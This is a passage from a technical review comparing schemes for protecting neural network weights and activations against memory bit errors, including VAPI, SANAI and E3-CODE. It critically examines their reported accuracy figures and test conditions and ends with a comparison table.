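A mix combines several types of fault. If type i occurs rᵢ times per stored bit and leaves eᵢ wrong bits on average, then

BER = Σ rᵢeᵢ

For the 32-bit faults in the mix that Ko and colleagues used, r is 0.05 × BER and e is 16.

### One BER, very different damage

A model with a billion INT8 weights fills 125 million codewords of 64 bits. The table shows how many of these codewords would contain more than the two errors that VAPI can correct. The bursts are 32 bits long, and each bit in them has a 50% chance of flipping.

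| BER | Independent flips | 32-bit bursts | Ko and colleagues' mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000005 | 500 | 575 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 500,000 | 575,000 |
| 6% | 93 million | 28 million | 31 million |

Whether a test with bursts is harsher than one with independent flips depends on the bit error rate (BER). At a BER of 10⁻⁶, bursts overload a hundred million times as many codewords as independent flips do. Above about 1.3%, independent flips overload more codewords because they put three or more errors in a large share of them, while bursts concentrate the errors and leave most codewords without any.

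The harm also depends on how many wrong bits each overloaded codeword contains. At 6%, the average is between four and five if flips are independent, and at least about 16 if they come in these bursts.

### Why VAPI failed in the BF16 test

VAPI always repairs single flips and adjacent pairs, but these account for only 3% of the wrong bits in Ko and colleagues' mix of faults. It repairs a 16-bit fault 0.2% of the time, when the fault flips no more than two bits, and almost never repairs a 32-bit fault. It therefore leaves about 97% of the wrong bits in place.

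In BF16, a few such faults are enough to ruin a run. The unprotected Llama-3.2-1B failed at a BER of around 10⁻¹⁰. At that rate, the mix produces about 23 faults per run, nearly all in activations, and VAPI can repair about five of them.

INT8 networks survive far more failed repairs. In *SANAI*'s comparison, ResNet-18 with VAPI scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10 at a BER of 6%, compared with 82.0% without errors. At that BER, a 64-bit codeword has 3.84 wrong bits on average. If the errors covered all the weights, at least 3% of the codewords must have had more than two wrong bits, however the errors were arranged, or about 41,000 failures in a network with 11 million weights. The INT8 format limits the damage from each failure, and VAPI limits it further by restoring the high bits it borrowed.

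Ko and colleagues had to adapt VAPI to BF16 by storing its check bits in exponent bits that they assumed the values did not use. That assumption holds for weights but not for large activations. VAPI was designed only for weights, so testing it on activations went beyond its intended use. The test is still relevant to anyone who runs a language model in BF16, because both weights and activations need protection.

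The same test also measured only how well VAPI corrects errors, not how well it detects them. When a code could not repair a block, the damaged values entered the network even if the decoder had flagged them. A real system could reload a flagged weight or set it to zero, and would then do better than the test's result of "close to no protection."

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's detection figures look too high. The paper reports that VAPI misses 0.006% of 32-bit faults, or 1 in 16,384, which is the rate for a code that uses its 14 check bits only to detect errors. A decoder that also corrects up to two errors should pass about 12.7% of such faults as good data.

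Weight Nulling's figures in the same paper are easier to explain because its parity check misses half of all scrambled weights. A 32-bit burst scrambles two BF16 weights, so at least one should escape detection 75% of the time, and the simulation gave 74.993%.

### The burst comparison

*SANAI* compares six schemes that hide check bits in weights, taking the results for the other five from E3-CODE, an earlier hidden-parity scheme. It measures retention, a network's accuracy with errors divided by its accuracy without them. The first three columns of figures below are averages over eight combinations of network and dataset. The last two, calculated from the individual scores, separate the ResNets from the compact networks MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0.

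| Scheme | 1.5% BER | 3% BER | 6% BER | 6%, ResNets | 6%, compact networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Nulling | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Opportunistic parity | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| VAPI | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| E3-CODE | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| E3-CODE-H | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| *SANAI* | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

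VAPI's 0.58 averages two very different outcomes. VAPI kept about 90% of the ResNets' accuracy but only 27% of the compact networks'. On ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 fell from 77.0% to 0.5%. Compact networks are probably more fragile because many of their filters have only a few weights, so there are fewer correct terms to outweigh a wrong one.

*SANAI*'s lead over E3-CODE-H also depends on the network. The two schemes are equal on ResNets, and E3-CODE-H is slightly ahead in three of the eight settings. MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet account for nearly 90% of the difference between the averages.

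Several figures in the comparison need checking:

- At a BER of 1.5%, Weight Nulling and VAPI have identical accuracy in all eight settings, to one decimal place. Two such different schemes would hardly produce that, so one column may repeat the other.
- At 6%, Weight Nulling scores 0.05% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% with both compact networks. A broken network should still score about 10% on ten classes by guessing.
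- *SANAI*'s own burst results for both ResNets on CIFAR-10 match its results for independent flips after rounding, at every BER that the two tests share. Either the bursts behaved like independent flips or the paper used the same runs twice.

The identical columns also make it hard to check the 122.5-fold gain. On ResNet-18, Weight Nulling appears to work at 1.5% and fail at 3%, while VAPI still works fairly well at 6%, which would be a gain of roughly two to four times. But if the Weight Nulling figures at 1.5% are wrong, its real limit could be much lower. A smaller gain at such high error rates would not refute Lee and Yang, since correcting a second error helps less as errors become more common.

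The paper also claims that *SANAI* tolerates a BER of 6% on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, four times the 1.5% that E3-CODE-H tolerates. The burst scores don't support this. At 6%, the network lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy with *SANAI* and 1.4 with E3-CODE-H, so E3-CODE-H would meet any limit on accuracy loss that *SANAI* meets at that rate.

### When the check bits stay clean

*SANAI* stores its check bits in carriers, which are layers that tolerate small changes. Its main tests put errors only in the protected layers and leave the carriers intact. If 20% of the weights are protected, a BER of 6% in those layers is 1.2% across the whole model. The other weights have no errors, even though the scheme doesn't protect them.

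E3-CODE keeps its check bits next to the data, so the comparison favors *SANAI* if E3-CODE's tests exposed those bits to errors.

According to the paper, the assumption that carriers stay free of errors fits errors from low voltage and Rowhammer. But low voltage can cause errors in any weak cell, so the carriers would stay free of errors only in a separate memory at normal voltage. A system with enough reliable memory for the carriers, which make up 80% of the model, could store the fragile 20% there instead and would not need the code.

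Another test put errors in every layer of ResNet-18 and compared storing the check bits in sequence with scattering them using the secret key.

| BER | Scattered check bits | Sequential check bits | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 6% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 12% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.8% |

With clean carriers, the same network reached 93.1% accuracy at a BER of 12%. Errors in the carriers therefore raised the accuracy loss from about 2 points to nearly 6, or to 16 with sequential storage. The paper claims that its flat accuracy curves do not depend on clean carriers, which holds at a BER of 6% but not at 12%.

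Scattering the check bits could help here because one carrier weight holds up to five of them, and removing the secret offset from a damaged weight can turn one flip into several wrong check bits. Sequential storage puts those errors in the same codeword, while scattering spreads them across several codewords. If errors in the check bits are independent, scattering should make no difference, because the errors are already spread evenly.

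Even so, 89.3% is surprisingly high. With about 127 exposed bits per codeword, about 77% of codewords should fail at a BER of 12%. Errors in the unprotected weights should also do serious harm, because independent flips at this rate change an INT8 weight by about 51 quantization steps (root mean square), more than the size of a typical weight. One possible explanation is that the carriers received fewer errors than the stated BER implies.

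The language-model tests also put errors in only part of the memory. They exclude the embedding tables and output layers, so their results do not cover faults that can occur anywhere in the model.

### Who ran the comparisons

All three assessments of VAPI come from teams promoting their own schemes. None of the papers repeats another's test under the same conditions, so none is an independent replication.

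Ko and colleagues compared the accuracy of RangeGuard, their range-based code, with that of Weight Nulling from 2017 and VAPI from 2022. They also describe PoP-ECC, a 2025 design for multi-bit errors that protects intermediate check bits instead of the weights, but they did not include it in the accuracy tests. PoP-ECC would have been a stronger baseline for the faults they chose.

*SANAI* and E3-CODE share two authors, Habibur Rahaman and Swarup Bhunia, so the team could presumably have run E3-CODE on the new paper's networks. *SANAI* instead copied E3-CODE's published results, which came from different trained models. Without errors, the ResNet-18 used for E3-CODE reached 82.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the one in *SANAI* reached 95.1%. Comparing retention corrects for this gap, but not for differences in how well the trained networks tolerate errors, which depend on their weights and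 the margins between their output scores.

The vision tests in *SANAI* also used one fixed random seed for each error rate, so they don't show how much the results vary by chance. In one series, ResNet-50 scored 78.6% at a bit error rate of 8% and 79.1% at 10%, although more errors should not raise accuracy. Small differences between schemes could therefore be due to chance.

All three papers use simulated faults. Ko and colleagues' mix of faults is the closest to real memory because its proportions come from field records, but those records cover DDR5, and the 50% chance of a flip within each damaged area is an assumption. A fair comparison would test every scheme on the same trained network with the same recorded faults, and would let each system respond to the errors it detects.

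### The main schemes compared

In the table, "extra memory" means storage beyond what the model and its hardware already use. "Exact" applies only when errors stay within a scheme's limits.

| Scheme | Data covered | Extra memory | Retraining | Hardware change | Repair | Faults tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED | Any | 6.25% on GPUs, 12.5% in servers; often built in | No | None where built in | Exact | Simulated faults and years of field use |
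| Weight Nulling | Weights | None | No | Parity check | Sets weight to zero | Independent flips, bursts, mixed faults |
| Guan and colleagues' hidden SECDED | INT8 weights | None | Yes | Small change to decoder | Exact | Independent flips |
| Lee and Yang's VAPI | INT8 weights | Little or none | No | Two-error decoder | Exact | Random errors, bursts, mixed faults |
| Huang, Siegel and Jiang's learned masks | Selected weight bits | 3.9% in main test | No, but needs a search | BCH decoder | Exact for selected bits | Independent flips |
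| MSET | Top exponent bit of each weight | None | No | None | Exact for that bit | Independent flips |
| Mubarik and colleagues' unequal code | Activations and partial sums | 6.25% for BF16 | No | New encoder and decoder | Exact for higher bits | Single flips and small clusters |
| Ko and colleagues' RangeGuard | Weights and activations | None beyond usual GPU check bits | No | New memory-controller logic | Approximate | Mixed faults |
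| MILR | Weights of convolutional networks | 54 to 102% of model size, in safe storage | No | None | Exact apart from rounding; partial for some layers | Independent flips, whole weights, whole layers |
| LM-Fix | Language-model weights | 1.9 to 5% | No | None | Exact for up to 50 weights per layer | Single and multiple flips |
| Li and colleagues' real-number code | Weights and layer arithmetic | None | No, but adjusts weights after training | None required | Exact apart from rounding | Random errors in up to 4% of a layer's weights |
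| *Rotated Robustness* | INT8 weights of linear layers | Up to 0.6% | No | None | None; limits the harm | Independent and chosen flips |
| *SANAI* | Top bits of fragile layers | None | No | Optional checker | Exact for top bits | Independent flips, mostly with clean carriers; bursts; chosen flips |
| Checksum and reload | Weights | Under 0.001%, plus a clean copy on disk | No | None | Exact | Chosen flips, in HASHTAG |
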